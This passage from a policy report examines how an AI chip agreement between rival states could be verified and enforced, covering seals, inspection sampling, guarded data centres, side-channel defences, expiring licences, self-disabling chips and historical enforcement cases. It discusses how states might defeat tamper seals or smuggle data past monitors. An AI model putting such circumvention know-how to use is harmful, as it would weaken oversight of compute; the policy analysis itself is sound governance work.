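The dispute had consequences even though neither side proved its case. Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026) reports that the Chinese authorities told AI companies not to buy the H20, citing security concerns, and that Nvidia stopped making it. By mid-May 2026 Chinese companies had not bought any of the more powerful H200 chips either, although the US had approved their sale. Brookings attributes this partly to China's wish to develop its own chips and partly to its fear that the US would cut off supplies again. A government with those motives would have had reason to discourage purchases whether or not the H20 had a back door.

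The suspicion is also unlikely to go away. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) describes an American bill that would require exported AI chips to be secured by a mechanism for detecting illegal diversion. Congress was negotiating it in November 2026 as part of the annual defence bill. The bill would allow ordinary inspections instead of hidden electronics, and it isn't evidence of what was in a chip sold in 2025. But an agreement that relies on sensors in foreign-made chips will face the question China put to Nvidia.

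The best answer is to let a government that might doubt the finding check the design before there is a dispute. Aarne and Petrie suggest starting with open-source security components, though they warn that experts may still miss a subtle, deliberate weakness. They cite speculation that America's National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards. Rivals would find it harder to slip in a weakness if they designed the components together and had to justify every choice.

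Aarne and Petrie also propose that production lines send finished processors to randomly chosen testing facilities, and that inspectors thoroughly test about one in every 1,000 finished devices. If somebody slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production, this sampling would have a 63 per cent chance of selecting at least one. Independent researchers could also receive randomly selected devices. Such tests would give other governments a record from people who were not involved in any later accusation.

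Physical protection is harder to verify than software, so Aarne and Petrie consider having rival blocs make the enclosures for each other's chips, which would give each bloc a strong reason to make them hard to open. This is a good way to satisfy the inspecting party, but it would do little to persuade anyone else, because the accused state could say that its rival designed the enclosure to fail. They also suggest putting one enclosure inside another, with a different bloc making each. This would produce better proof, because if both were damaged, the accused state would also have to explain the failure of its own enclosure.

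### Stages that end in a finding

Most findings will be less clear than an altered chip that three laboratories have identified. In November 2026, for example, researchers reported traces of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in six Chinese AI models. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) mentions overseas data centres as one way Chinese companies may have gained access to the chips. Even if the traces are genuine, they don't show that anyone smuggled a chip into China.

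Baker and colleagues list options that could make up most of the investigative steps that Cankaya wants both sides to agree on in advance:

- *Clarification.* The inspecting party asks for an explanation. A permanent commission of experts from both sides can settle many misunderstandings at this stage.
- *Focused investigation.* Inspectors take larger samples, interview more staff or examine one building closely. The IAEA sometimes has a nuclear plant measure its whole inventory again, which is slow and costly. The expense also gives operators a reason to avoid careless anomalies.
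- *More intrusive checks.* A test that normally reports only pass or fail may release more information. People may also examine records that only computers could see before, starting with the state's own employees and ending, if necessary, with foreign inspectors reading its code.
- *A precautionary pause.* In an extreme case, the state turns off some or all of its chips during the investigation.

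Baker and colleagues also discuss partial penalties for ambiguous findings, which could stop a state from committing many small violations that are each hard to prove.

The first steps cost little, but a pause is expensive. Idling 100,000 H100s would cost about $4.8 million a day at the price of $2 per chip-hour that Baker and colleagues assume. A rival might raise false alarms to cause such a pause. To limit this, the agreement could restrict the pause to the suspect hall, set a time limit, and require the accuser to pay if the investigation finds nothing.

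Each step needs a deadline and a rule for what happens if the state refuses to take it. A place to talk is not enough. The INF treaty's commission could bring the two sides together, but Russia could keep denying the charge, and the commission could not reach a finding without Russia's agreement. A chip agreement could instead let a panel whose members both sides had approved before any accusation decide, and require it to publish its reasons and any dissenting opinions.

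Cankaya's two possible findings, technical error and malice, may also be too few. A state that keeps inspectors away from a suspect chip may be hiding tampering, or it may be protecting a military program unrelated to the agreement. The panel should also be able to find that the state refused a step it had promised to take. Other governments can verify a refusal much more easily than an intention, provided the request and the deadline were public.

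## What responses could follow, and do states carry them out?

Even if the panel finds that the state altered its chips, and most governments accept the finding, the state loses nothing until somebody acts. Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, made this point in his 1961 article "After Detection, What?". He thought the arms control debate focused too much on how to catch violators. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, quotes his warning that even near-certain detection will not deter a state that expects to "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction". The state has to lose more from the reaction than it gains from the violation, which is the inequality used throughout the example.

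Iklé had set out the possible reactions a year earlier in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960). He expected little from world opinion because the public soon forgets. He thought political and economic sanctions would be hard for governments to keep up and would work better on cautious violators than on adventurous ones. The injured state could also restore the military position it would have had without the agreement, or go further and punish the violator.

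Rivals deter cheating only weakly if they respond to a secret training run just by dropping their own limits. A state that cheats would then gain a lead if it escaped detection and lose only the benefits of the agreement if it were caught. Iklé therefore wanted governments to show in advance that they would make two sacrifices, spending more on defence and accepting the risk of sharper competition.

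### Why a government may look away

A violation has usually already happened by the time inspectors prove it, and punishing it may endanger a long-term policy that the injured government values more. Iklé expected governments to protect such policies. In March 1935, for example, Germany announced that it was rebuilding its army in breach of the Treaty of Versailles. Three months later, Britain signed an agreement letting Germany build a navy up to 35 per cent the size of Britain's, although the treaty forbade that too.

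A government can also avoid imposing a penalty by not making the finding that would trigger it. From 1985, American law barred most aid to Pakistan unless the president certified each year that the country had no nuclear bomb. Presidents Reagan and Bush kept certifying this while Pakistan helped the US arm Afghan fighters against the Soviet Union. Bush stopped in October 1990, after Soviet troops had left Afghanistan.

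Roberts adds that when an agreement has many members, most may not feel threatened by a particular violation. Middle Eastern states took little interest in North Korea's nuclear programme, and East Asian states took little interest in Iraq's. Governments may also find it easier to argue with the US about its evidence than to join sanctions. With AI chips, a government whose companies rent computing power from the accused state would have a reason to call for more tests.

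### What rivals could do to a state that tampers

| Response | How soon it has an effect | Who else it hurts |
|---|---|---|
| Ending chip sales | At once for new chips, but existing chips keep running | Chip makers and their suppliers |
| Withholding firmware updates | Within months if firmware expires, otherwise slowly | Users left with unrepaired security flaws |
| Refusing operating licences | At the next renewal | Honest companies using the same data centres |
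| Withholding spare parts | Over months or years | Repair firms and the data centre's customers |
| Closer inspection | Within days or weeks, if the state lets inspectors in | Operators, who lose working time |
| Sanctions on firms and officials | Weeks to announce, longer to hurt | Foreign banks and trading partners |
| Release from reciprocal limits | As soon as rivals can start their own training runs | Everyone, if the limits were there for safety |

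Ending chip sales limits what the state can do later, but it would still have its 100,000 accelerators, easily enough for large training runs. Ending sales also costs the seller money. When the US began requiring licences for Nvidia's H20 in April 2025, the company took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments.

Current accelerators run without regular updates, so withholding firmware would have little effect at first. Aarne and Petrie describe chips on which each update lasts for a fixed period, for example three months, and every approving government must sign the next one. If rivals caught the state at a random moment, the firmware would have 45 days left on average, less than the 56 days DeepSeek needed to train V3. But altered chips might ignore the expiry date, and the penalty would then affect only unaltered chips. A single government could also block updates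 to everyone's chips until the others met its demands. Aarne and Petrie suggest letting a majority extend the old version, but with only three approvers, two could combine to make demands of the third.

Licences can be more selective because each one applies to a single device. Aarne and Petrie would refuse licences to chips that a state reports missing, so that a state that had really lost chips could show that nobody was using them. This again requires hardware that stops working if it has no licence.

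The effect of withholding spare parts depends on how often chips fail. If 2 per cent failed each month, the lower end of IBM's experience, and none were repaired, the state would have about 78,000 chips left after a year. It would take more than seven years to fall to the 16,000 needed to train Llama 3. At the 0.45 per cent a year reported by the American supercomputing centre, withholding parts would have little effect.

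Closer inspection is the cheapest response. Increasing the sample from 299 chips to 2,995 would let inspectors find a violation one tenth as large, and at 1,000 chips per inspector it would take three people instead of one. A violator might even offer this. Aarne and Petrie think it could accept more intrusive inspections for a time to make up for the mistrust it had caused, although finding one secret data centre would always leave doubt about whether there were others.

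Sanctions could freeze the foreign assets of the laboratory that altered the chips, of the data centre's operator and of the officials who gave the order. They would hurt an AI company that sells its services abroad much more than a military laboratory with no foreign customers, so a state planning to tamper could limit the harm by giving the work to the military laboratory.

In Aarne and Petrie's model of two rival powers, the penalty for a violation is that the other side no longer has to keep to its own limits. This penalty requires no vote and no supplier, but it brings back the danger that the agreement was meant to reduce, and the punishing states share that danger. A narrower response is possible because the law of treaties allows a state to suspend part of a treaty after a material breach. If the violator had secretly used 115,000 chip-days, its rivals could each allow themselves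 one extra run of that size. By Iklé's reasoning, this would only restore the balance, so the rivals would also have to do something that leaves the violator worse off.

### What happens when the state makes its own chips

The first four responses in the table depend on foreign suppliers. That dependence is shrinking for China, the state most often discussed as a party to such an agreement. Deng's *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* reported in June 2026 that the two Chinese companies were set to dominate the country's AI server market. Analysts expect Chinese accelerators to supply 90% of the domestic market, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*. Huawei's Eric Xu says the company's Ascend chips already outsell Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026), though Huawei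 concedes that Nvidia's share is hard to measure.

A chipmaker can hold a large share of the market and still not make enough chips to meet demand. Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, reports that Huawei has brought forward the training version of its Ascend 960 by nine months, but that supply cannot keep up. The chip is due to go on sale in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). While China is short of chips, losing foreign ones would still hurt it, and the scale of smuggling suggests that Chinese buyers still want them badly.

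In the example, the state's loss from punishment was 50. Suppose 30 of that came from losing foreign chips and 20 from other sanctions. If domestic chips of equal quality replaced 90 per cent of the foreign ones, the loss from foreign chips would fall to 3 and the total to 23. The chance of punishment needed to deter a gain of 10 would then rise from 20 per cent to about 43 per cent, even with the same seals and inspectors.

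Ansari sees a limit on the whole approach, which is that governments can require new protections in chips only while the most advanced ones come from a few companies, chiefly Taiwan's TSMC. Ansari also cites a game-theoretic model by Yoon and others in which very strict export controls backfire by speeding up the rival's own industry. Cutting off a violator's chips could have the same effect, and it would also give every other importer a reason to find a second supplier, so threatening a cutoff may be more useful than carrying it out.

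Suppliers of chipmaking equipment would keep some influence for longer. Aarne and Petrie note that no single state has a complete domestic supply chain for the most advanced chips. But refusing to sell or service machines takes effect slowly, and the violator may have supplies of its own to withhold. In 2025 China responded to American trade measures by requiring licences to export rare earths, which manufacturers around the world need for magnets.

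Rivals would have a different kind of leverage if a state kept some of its chips abroad. Harack and colleagues point out that a state leaving an agreement might seize any hardware on its own territory. It could not seize chips it had agreed to keep in a neutral country, so it could lose access to them by leaving. But a state that feared being cut off without cause would be reluctant to put many chips there.

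### North Korea breaks the seals

In 1994 North Korea agreed with the US to freeze its plutonium plants at Yongbyon. IAEA inspectors sealed equipment there and installed cameras. In return North Korea was to receive two power reactors and, until the first was ready, 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year. The threat of sanctions seems to have helped. Roberts reports that the American negotiator, Robert Gallucci, said it played an important part in North Korea's decision.

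The US accused North Korea in October 2002 of a secret programme to enrich uranium, and in November the US and its partners decided to stop supplying North Korea with oil. On 22 December the IAEA announced that North Korea had begun to cut the seals and disable the cameras. North Korea expelled the inspectors, who left on 31 December, and announced on 10 January 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

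Nobody doubted that North Korea had broken the seals on its government's orders, so the first four steps in the example had succeeded within days. The IAEA's board reported North Korea to the UN Security Council in February 2003, and the Council discussed the matter in April without taking action. It first imposed sanctions on 14 October 2006, five days after North Korea tested a nuclear bomb. North Korea had carried out six tests by the end of 2017.

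The response was weak for several reasons. China opposed sanctions, the US was preparing to invade Iraq, and North Korean artillery could reach Seoul, which made any use of force very dangerous. The US and its partners had already cut off oil shipments, their quickest penalty, over the earlier accusation. North Korea may also have wanted the bomb so much that no penalty others were willing to impose would have stopped it.

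### Sanctions on Iran return

The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran tried to ensure in advance that a serious breach would be punished. It lifted UN sanctions, but any participant could report such a breach to the Security Council. The sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. A permanent member that accused Iran could therefore use its veto, which normally lets powerful states protect their friends, to make sure the sanctions returned.

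Britain, France and Germany started the process on 28 August 2025. Russia and China tried to delay it but failed, and the sanctions returned on the night of 27 September, on time and as designed.

However, a state still had to start the process. Iran first exceeded the agreement's limits in July 2019, after the US had left the agreement and restored its own sanctions. The US tried to bring back the UN sanctions in 2020, but most Council members held that it had given up the right to do so. The Europeans waited more than six years after the first breach, until seven weeks before the power to restore the sanctions was due to expire.

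Enforcement then weakened. In September 2026, Russia and China ended the UN's independent monitoring of the sanctions, which they maintain are no longer in force (Nichols 2026, *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*). *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council* (Kossaify 2026) describes a committee unable to function in the same month that the IAEA referred Iran to the Council for the first time in 20 years. The US has since sought a new body to monitor the sanctions (Massoud 2026, *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions*).

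Iran hasn't returned to compliance. It agreed with the IAEA in September 2025 on how inspections could resume, but ended that arrangement in November. A year later it was still refusing access to the sites that Israel and the US had bombed in June 2025 (Murphy 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*). The sanctions did not get the inspectors back in, but it is impossible to say what they would have achieved alone, because the bombing came before the sanctions returned and another war began in February 2026.

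### Sanctions for cyberattacks

Cyberattacks provide more cases and are a closer parallel to firmware tampering. The US sanctioned North Korea in January 2015, less than six weeks after the attack on Sony Pictures. North Korean hackers later released the WannaCry worm in 2017 and stole about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in 2025. The US sanctioned Russia in December 2016 for interfering in the presidential election. Within six months, Russia's military intelligence service released NotPetya, which did billions of dollars of damage. The US imposed more sanctions in March 2018, and the SolarWinds intrusions came to light in December 2020.

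Sanctions may have had some effect in these cases, since both countries might have attacked more often without them. But both were already under heavy sanctions for other reasons, so another set gave them little more to lose.

The best evidence that a threat can work comes from China. In September 2015, with American sanctions reportedly days away, President Xi Jinping promised that China would not steal trade secrets by hacking. The security company FireEye later found that intrusions by 72 groups it linked to China had fallen sharply. But the fall had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the promise, around the time the US indicted five Chinese officers for hacking. Xi was also reorganising the Chinese armed forces, which may explain part of the fall. By 2018 American officials were saying that China had broken the promise.

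Delay matters especially for chips, because a training run can be over in weeks.

| Violation | Penalty | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| North Korea breaks seals, December 2002 | UN sanctions, October 2006 | Nearly 4 years |
| Iran exceeds limits, July 2019 | UN sanctions return, September 2025 | Over 6 years |
| Sony attack, November 2014 | US sanctions, January 2015 | Under 6 weeks |
| NotPetya, June 2017 | US sanctions, March 2018 | Nearly 9 months |
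| SolarWinds, discovered December 2020 | US sanctions, April 2021 | 4 months |

Only the response to the Sony attack would have come before the end of a 56-day run, and one government imposed it alone.

### Fixing the penalty in advance

If governments decide on a penalty only after a violation, the violator can hope to talk them out of it. In the example, an accepted finding had a 0.5 chance of leading to a penalty. If a rule fixed in advance raised this to 0.9, the overall chance of punishment would rise from 0.15 to 0.27. The expected penalty would be 13.6, more than the gain of 10, so the state would comply.

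The automatic rule would also lead to more penalties for false findings. Suppose an honest state has a one in ten chance of facing a false finding that other governments accept. The automatic rule penalises the state for nine in ten such findings, while governments using their own judgement notice the weak evidence and penalise it for only two in ten. Using the earlier formula for accidental failures, the deterrent is worth 12.4 with the automatic rule and 7.4 with judgement, so still only the automatic rule deters the state. It would keep deterring the state until the chance of a false finding reached about 29 per cent.

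But an honest state would expect to lose 4.5 from wrongful punishment under the automatic rule, compared with 1 under judgement. In this example, the main danger of automatic penalties is that honest states refuse to join, or leave after the first mistake. Accurate findings matter more under an automatic rule because nobody corrects errors later.

The US has tried automatic penalties for nuclear tests. A 1994 law required sanctions on countries such as India and Pakistan if they tested a nuclear bomb. India tested in May 1998, and President Clinton imposed the sanctions within two days of the first test. Pakistan saw this and still tested its own bombs later that month. Congress began to loosen the sanctions within months, and the US lifted most of them in 2001, when it needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan. The sanctions were certain and quick, but too small for what was at stake, and both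 governments may have guessed that they wouldn't last.

The Iranian and Pakistani cases suggest that writing a penalty into law moves the political decision earlier. Governments argued over when to report Iran, and American presidents chose what to certify about Pakistan. A chip agreement could let the panel's finding start the waiting period before the penalty, so that no government had to repeat the accusation. Governments would then put pressure on the panel. A 30-day wait, as in the Iranian agreement, would give the accused state time to have a second laboratory examine the remaining chips. The accused state would need the support of a majority to stop the penalty.

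### Starting small

The consequences can also grow with the evidence and the size of the violation. A chip agreement might use steps like these:

1. *A broken seal with no proven alteration.* The state replaces the seal and accepts a larger sample for six months.
2. *A missed deadline for access.* Deliveries of new chips and spare parts stop until inspectors get in.
3. *Altered chips, but no proof that the government was involved.* The company responsible loses its chips and its foreign suppliers.
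4. *A secret training run on government orders.* Sanctions fall on the officials, chip sales stop for several years, and rivals may exceed their own limits by a fixed amount.

The first two steps could be automatic because a mistake would do little harm and be easy to reverse. The last two could follow the 30-day rule. For doubtful cases, Baker and colleagues suggest imposing the whole penalty with some probability, as an alternative to a partial penalty. A sure loss of 20 is the same on average as a 40 per cent chance of losing 50, but a government would have trouble defending sanctions chosen by lottery.

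Mild first penalties encourage small violations. If altering 100 chips led only to extra inspections, a state could do it 20 times and have enough chips for a training run the size of DeepSeek's. The agreement should therefore add up violations over several years and treat the total as a single violation. It should also hold some penalties in reserve. Oil shipments to North Korea had already stopped when it cut the seals, and all the UN sanctions on Iran returned at once, so in both cases the violator had less left to lose by going further.

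A penalty can also give the state a reason to stop, if it knows what would end the penalty. Roberts found in 2001 that few violators had returned to compliance without a change of regime. Libya did so under the same regime in December 2003, when it gave up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes after years of sanctions and months of secret talks. The US lifted most of its sanctions the following year. To end the penalty, a state that had altered its chips might have to hand them over, let inspectors interview the engineers, and accept inspection samples ten times the normal size for two years.

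## Where is tamper evidence enough, and where are guards or self-disabling chips needed?

Breaking a chip's seal doesn't slow the chip down. If the state in the example throws out the inspectors, its 100,000 accelerators will keep running, regardless of what its rivals have proved. They could repeat DeepSeek V3's training run in little more than a day if the work spread perfectly across the chips. Evidence of tampering restrains a holder only while the holder has something to lose, which varies with the setting.

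| | Exported under licence | Covered by a treaty between rivals | Held by a state that has openly broken its commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual holder | A company abroad | A rival government and its companies | The same government, after leaving the agreement |
| Access for inspectors | What the licence requires and the host country allows | Whatever the two sides negotiate, possibly including permanent guards | None |
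| Wish for secrecy | Strong in a company that wants more chips, weak in a smuggler who has vanished | Strong while the state values its rivals' restraint | None |
| Penalty still available | No more chips, and sometimes prosecution | Sanctions and the end of the rivals' own limits | Little, if rivals have already used most of it |
| What could work | Evidence and location checks, with expiring licences for chips that disappear | Evidence, with guards while seals remain unproven | Chips that stop working |

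### Chips exported under licence

Tamper evidence works well against an established company. Petrie and Aarne expect a company under domestic regulation to involve only a few trusted employees, for fear of whistleblowers, and to alter only as many chips as it could plausibly report lost. A cloud company abroad is in a similar position, unless its government is helping it. The exporter can also refuse the next shipment without other governments' agreement.

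Deterrence works less well against smugglers because, as Aarne and Petrie point out, the people most likely to misuse chips are the least likely to respond to sanctions. Location checks can deter a legitimate buyer from reselling chips, but they can't do much about a chip whose new owner refuses to answer them. For those cases, Aarne and Petrie suggest chips that run only near a trusted server, or only with a current licence.

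An exporter can impose such a mechanism alone, since only the exporter has to trust it. Buyers may look for another supplier, though, and China's reaction to the H20 suggests that even a suspected off-switch can deter them. A lock based on distance is less open to abuse than individual licences, because whoever runs the servers can choose the permitted places but can't single out one customer's chips. Neither can detect every misuse. For example, searching software for flaws involves the same computation whether the customer wants to repair them or exploit them.

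### Where American law stands

The Chip Security Act would require some of this for American exports. Rehman quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. Within a year of enactment, the commerce secretary would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips that are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. Periodic on-site audits or inventories would count, but they are one of about four options, and the Commerce Department would choose.

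The quoted requirement concerns illegal diversion, so it covers where a chip is, not whether anybody has altered it. A chip with a rewired counter could meet the requirement by staying in its approved building. An auditor who only counted serial numbers wouldn't check the chip's seal.

Rehman, who claims no legal experience, objects that "periodic" audits don't have to be random or at short notice, so a buyer could move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrived. This is a serious weakness for any scheme that relies on random sampling. Rehman also thinks the one-year maximum is too long, though the department could act sooner.

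The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, objected in March 2026 that the tracking requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said the company could do the tracking. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to the magazine's questions.

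Foster wants the bill to pass, so this account is weak evidence on its own. But the objection applies mainly to chips that report their location by answering signals, which is the most demanding option. Sending an auditor requires no new technology, and the committee's text calls only for techniques that are feasible when the Act becomes law.

In early December 2026 Congress was still negotiating the annual defence bill, which may include the Chip Security Act, so the Act was not yet law and its wording on audits could still change. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed a group of bills restricting chip sales to China that committee members want in the defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The report doesn't name the Act.

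### Seals or guards for a treaty between rivals?

Ansari and the flexHEG paper argue that tamper evidence is enough where a violator wants secrecy, mainly because a state would have to alter many chips one at a time. Aarne and Petrie think an agreement based on evidence may also be more stable than one enforced by the chips themselves. If one side discovers that the other is cheating, it can drop its own limits the same day, because its chips don't enforce them. If the chips did enforce the rules, a state that had secretly learned to get around them would gain a head start while its rival worked out how to remove the limits from its own chips.

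Under this argument, an apparent weakness of tamper evidence, that the chips keep running after tampering, is part of the deterrent. But the argument depends on quick discovery, which a seal that inspectors check once a year doesn't provide.

Cankaya doubts that seals and physical fingerprints can be relied on so heavily. Outsiders don't know what a rival's laboratories can do, so passing every public test doesn't show that a seal will hold. Cankaya would therefore watch who enters the data centre and continuously monitor the outer perimeter, the cabling of the monitoring equipment, and any suspicious radio or sound emissions from the servers. Inspectors would check the seals from time to time, as one layer among several. Guards also shorten the delay in detection, since they can see someone remove a tray from its rack on the night it happens.

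The two positions partly overlap. Aarne and Petrie also propose tamper-resistant cameras as a supplement to inspections, and Scher and Thiergart count video surveillance as a form of tamper evidence. The remaining dispute is whether sealed chips can safely be left alone between visits. Cankaya has the better case for now where rival states are involved, because Petrie and Aarne themselves think states can probably defeat the best current enclosures. Seals and occasional visits may still be enough for a company without a state laboratory's help.

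Guards have limits too. They won't notice an attacker changing firmware over the network, and they can't find a backdoor planted at the factory. The state can also expel them, although its rivals would then know at once that something was wrong.

### What a guarded facility costs

*Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), from MIRI, where Cankaya works, estimates that the defences for a guarded data centre could cost less than 1 per cent of the price of the cluster. They are meant to stop the owner from smuggling data past the network taps, for example by radio, by ultrasound through the cooling water, or along the power cables. The design encloses each group of eight racks in sheet metal, with radio jammers inside and filters on the power cables. A plate of tempered glass under each rack shatters if somebody drills up from a tunnel.

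The defences can let a little data through. At 5 kilobits a second, smuggling out a model with 70 billion parameters would take more than three years.

MIRI estimates that the parts would cost $35,000 to $150,000 for eight racks worth $32 million. For the 100,000 chips in the example, the parts would cost $6 million to $26 million and the racks about $5.6 billion. MIRI based its estimate on three weeks of research and assumed mass production, and nobody has yet tested a prototype of the whole design. Isolating the optical cables of a cluster used for the largest training runs could add several per cent.

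The figure also leaves out guards and inspections. Suppose the site has 20 guard posts, staffing each one around the clock takes five people, and each person costs $150,000 a year. The guards would cost $15 million a year, or about 0.3 per cent of the price of the racks.

Taking equipment apart can cost more than that. MIRI notes that destructively inspecting ten racks would use up tens of millions of dollars of hardware. In the example, it would cost $40 million. If the state had altered 2,048 chips and kept them together in 29 racks, ten racks picked at random would have only a 19 per cent chance of including one of the 29. Picking 145 chips at random from the whole fleet would give a 95 per cent chance of including an altered one. Those chips would cost about $8 million, or $32 million if removing each one ruined a tray of four.

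Money is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle. States will find it harder to accept a rival's guards inside the building, particularly if some of the chips do military work. Cankaya tries to limit the intrusion by keeping confidential data on the site and having the sensors send only an alarm. The guards will still learn who works there, when staff come in and what equipment they bring.

### Chips that stop working

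A state that has openly broken its commitments can ignore seals and send guards home, so Petrie and Aarne want self-disabling chips to back promises about future use. A licence that expires can also stop the chip without damaging it.

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, describes how expiring licences could work. Each chip would contain thousands of small, independent security blocks, and each block would go through the same steps:

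1. When the chip is switched on, the block's usage allowance is zero.
2. The block generates a random number, which the owner passes to the licensing authority.
3. The authority signs a licence for that number, so nobody can use an old licence again.
4. The block checks the signature and increases its allowance. Every operation it permits uses up some of the allowance.
5. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops doing a small but essential job, such as routing data between parts of the chip.

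A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5 per cent of an H100. An attacker would have to get past all of them without damaging the chip. If each alteration had a 99.9 per cent chance of success, only about one chip in 22,000 would survive 10,000 of them. But a shared design flaw could let an attacker defeat every block at once, so Petrie recommends putting several different designs on each chip. The attacker Petrie mainly considers is a secret non-state project with about $1 billion, while this report is concerned with the more ambitious case of a state attacking the chips openly.

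A longer licence also lets a state keep using its chips for longer after it leaves the agreement. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that a network failure doesn't stop honest users. A state planning to leave would do so just after a renewal, and a week-long licence would then give its 100,000 chips 700,000 chip-days, enough for six training runs the size of DeepSeek V3's.

Licences alone also leave the owner unlimited time to work on a chip. Petrie and Aarne list three ways a chip could destroy itself when a sensor detects tampering. Capacitors, which might be possible to add to existing chips, could apply too much voltage to vital parts. Antifuses, tiny links that a high voltage connects permanently, would have to be part of the original design. The most experimental option is nanothermite, a reactive material that would burn critical circuits. A less destructive method encrypts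 the firmware with a key that tampering destroys, but a single leaked copy of the firmware could then get every disabled chip working again.

None of these measures constrains a state that has enough chips without them. Aarne and Petrie note that a developer willing to break the rules openly could move its work to hardware without the mechanism.

### Accidents and sabotage

A chip that destroys itself by mistake cannot be recovered. If one chip in a thousand did so each year, the state would lose 100 chips, worth about $5.6 million at the rack price above. The state might tolerate that, but accidents often come in groups, and a sensor fault that destroyed a hall of 10,000 chips would cost about $560 million. Expiring licences are safer in this respect because the authority can issue new ones. However, every chip would stop permanently if someone destroyed all copies of the authority's signing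 keys.

The holder state will also fear deliberate misuse. In a crisis, rivals could shut down its AI systems by withholding licences. Petrie and Aarne warn that states might plant backdoors that disable accelerators on a signal, or that introduce small errors to slow the owner's research, much as Stuxnet sabotaged Iran's centrifuges.

Aarne and Petrie suggest that a licence from any one of several major states could be enough, so a chip would turn off only if all of them refused to license it. This would protect an honest state from its rivals, but a violator could also keep its chips running by licensing them itself, if it were one of those states, or by asking a friendly government that was. Requiring all of those states to sign each licence would solve that problem but, as with expiring firmware, would let any one of them shut down everyone's chips.

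They also propose that chips always allow some work, such as running approved models or computing in small clusters. A shutdown would then stop large training runs without stopping everything else that depends on AI. This would make sabotage less damaging, but it would also weaken the penalty for a real violation.

Aarne and Petrie worry most about a one-sided failure, in which a state secretly finds a flaw that frees all its own chips, then vetoes any change to the rules that still bind its rivals. They think this possibility alone could make built-in rules unacceptable to important states. They see a stronger case for such rules if breaking them for a few hours could bring a decisive advantage or a catastrophe, but in April 2025 they did not find that plausible.

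### How soon each could be ready

| Estimate | What it covers | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks or months | A guarded facility with monitoring equipment | Cankaya's requirement for the design, not a forecast |
| 1 to 5 years | Tamper-evident chips, including cameras and seals | Scher and Thiergart's quick estimate from November 2024 |
| 1 to 5 years | Chips that destroy their own capabilities if someone tampers with them | The same, though with more technical work still to do |
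| 2 to 4 years | FlexHEG devices added to existing hardware, or a firmware version | Petrie and Aarne, if integration proves straightforward |
| 3.7 to 7.9 years | New chips with built-in protection displacing older ones | Petrie and Aarne, from a trend in Nvidia's installed chips and a rough guess about redesign |

Scher and Thiergart have low confidence in most of their estimates, which assume political will comparable to that behind the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. They give the same time range for chips that show tampering and chips that respond to it, so their estimates don't show that tamper-evident chips would be ready sooner. A tamper-evident enclosure is probably simpler to build, which is a better reason to expect tamper-evident chips first.

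The range of 3.7 to 7.9 years assumes that the stock of computing power keeps growing at its recent pace. If growth slowed, older chips would stay useful for longer. Even at the recent pace, if manufacturers began work in January 2027, new chips would not displace older ones until sometime between late 2030 and late 2034. A treaty that took effect in 2028 would therefore have to cover many chips with no built-in protection. The protections inspectors could add to those chips in time are guards, cameras and simple seals.
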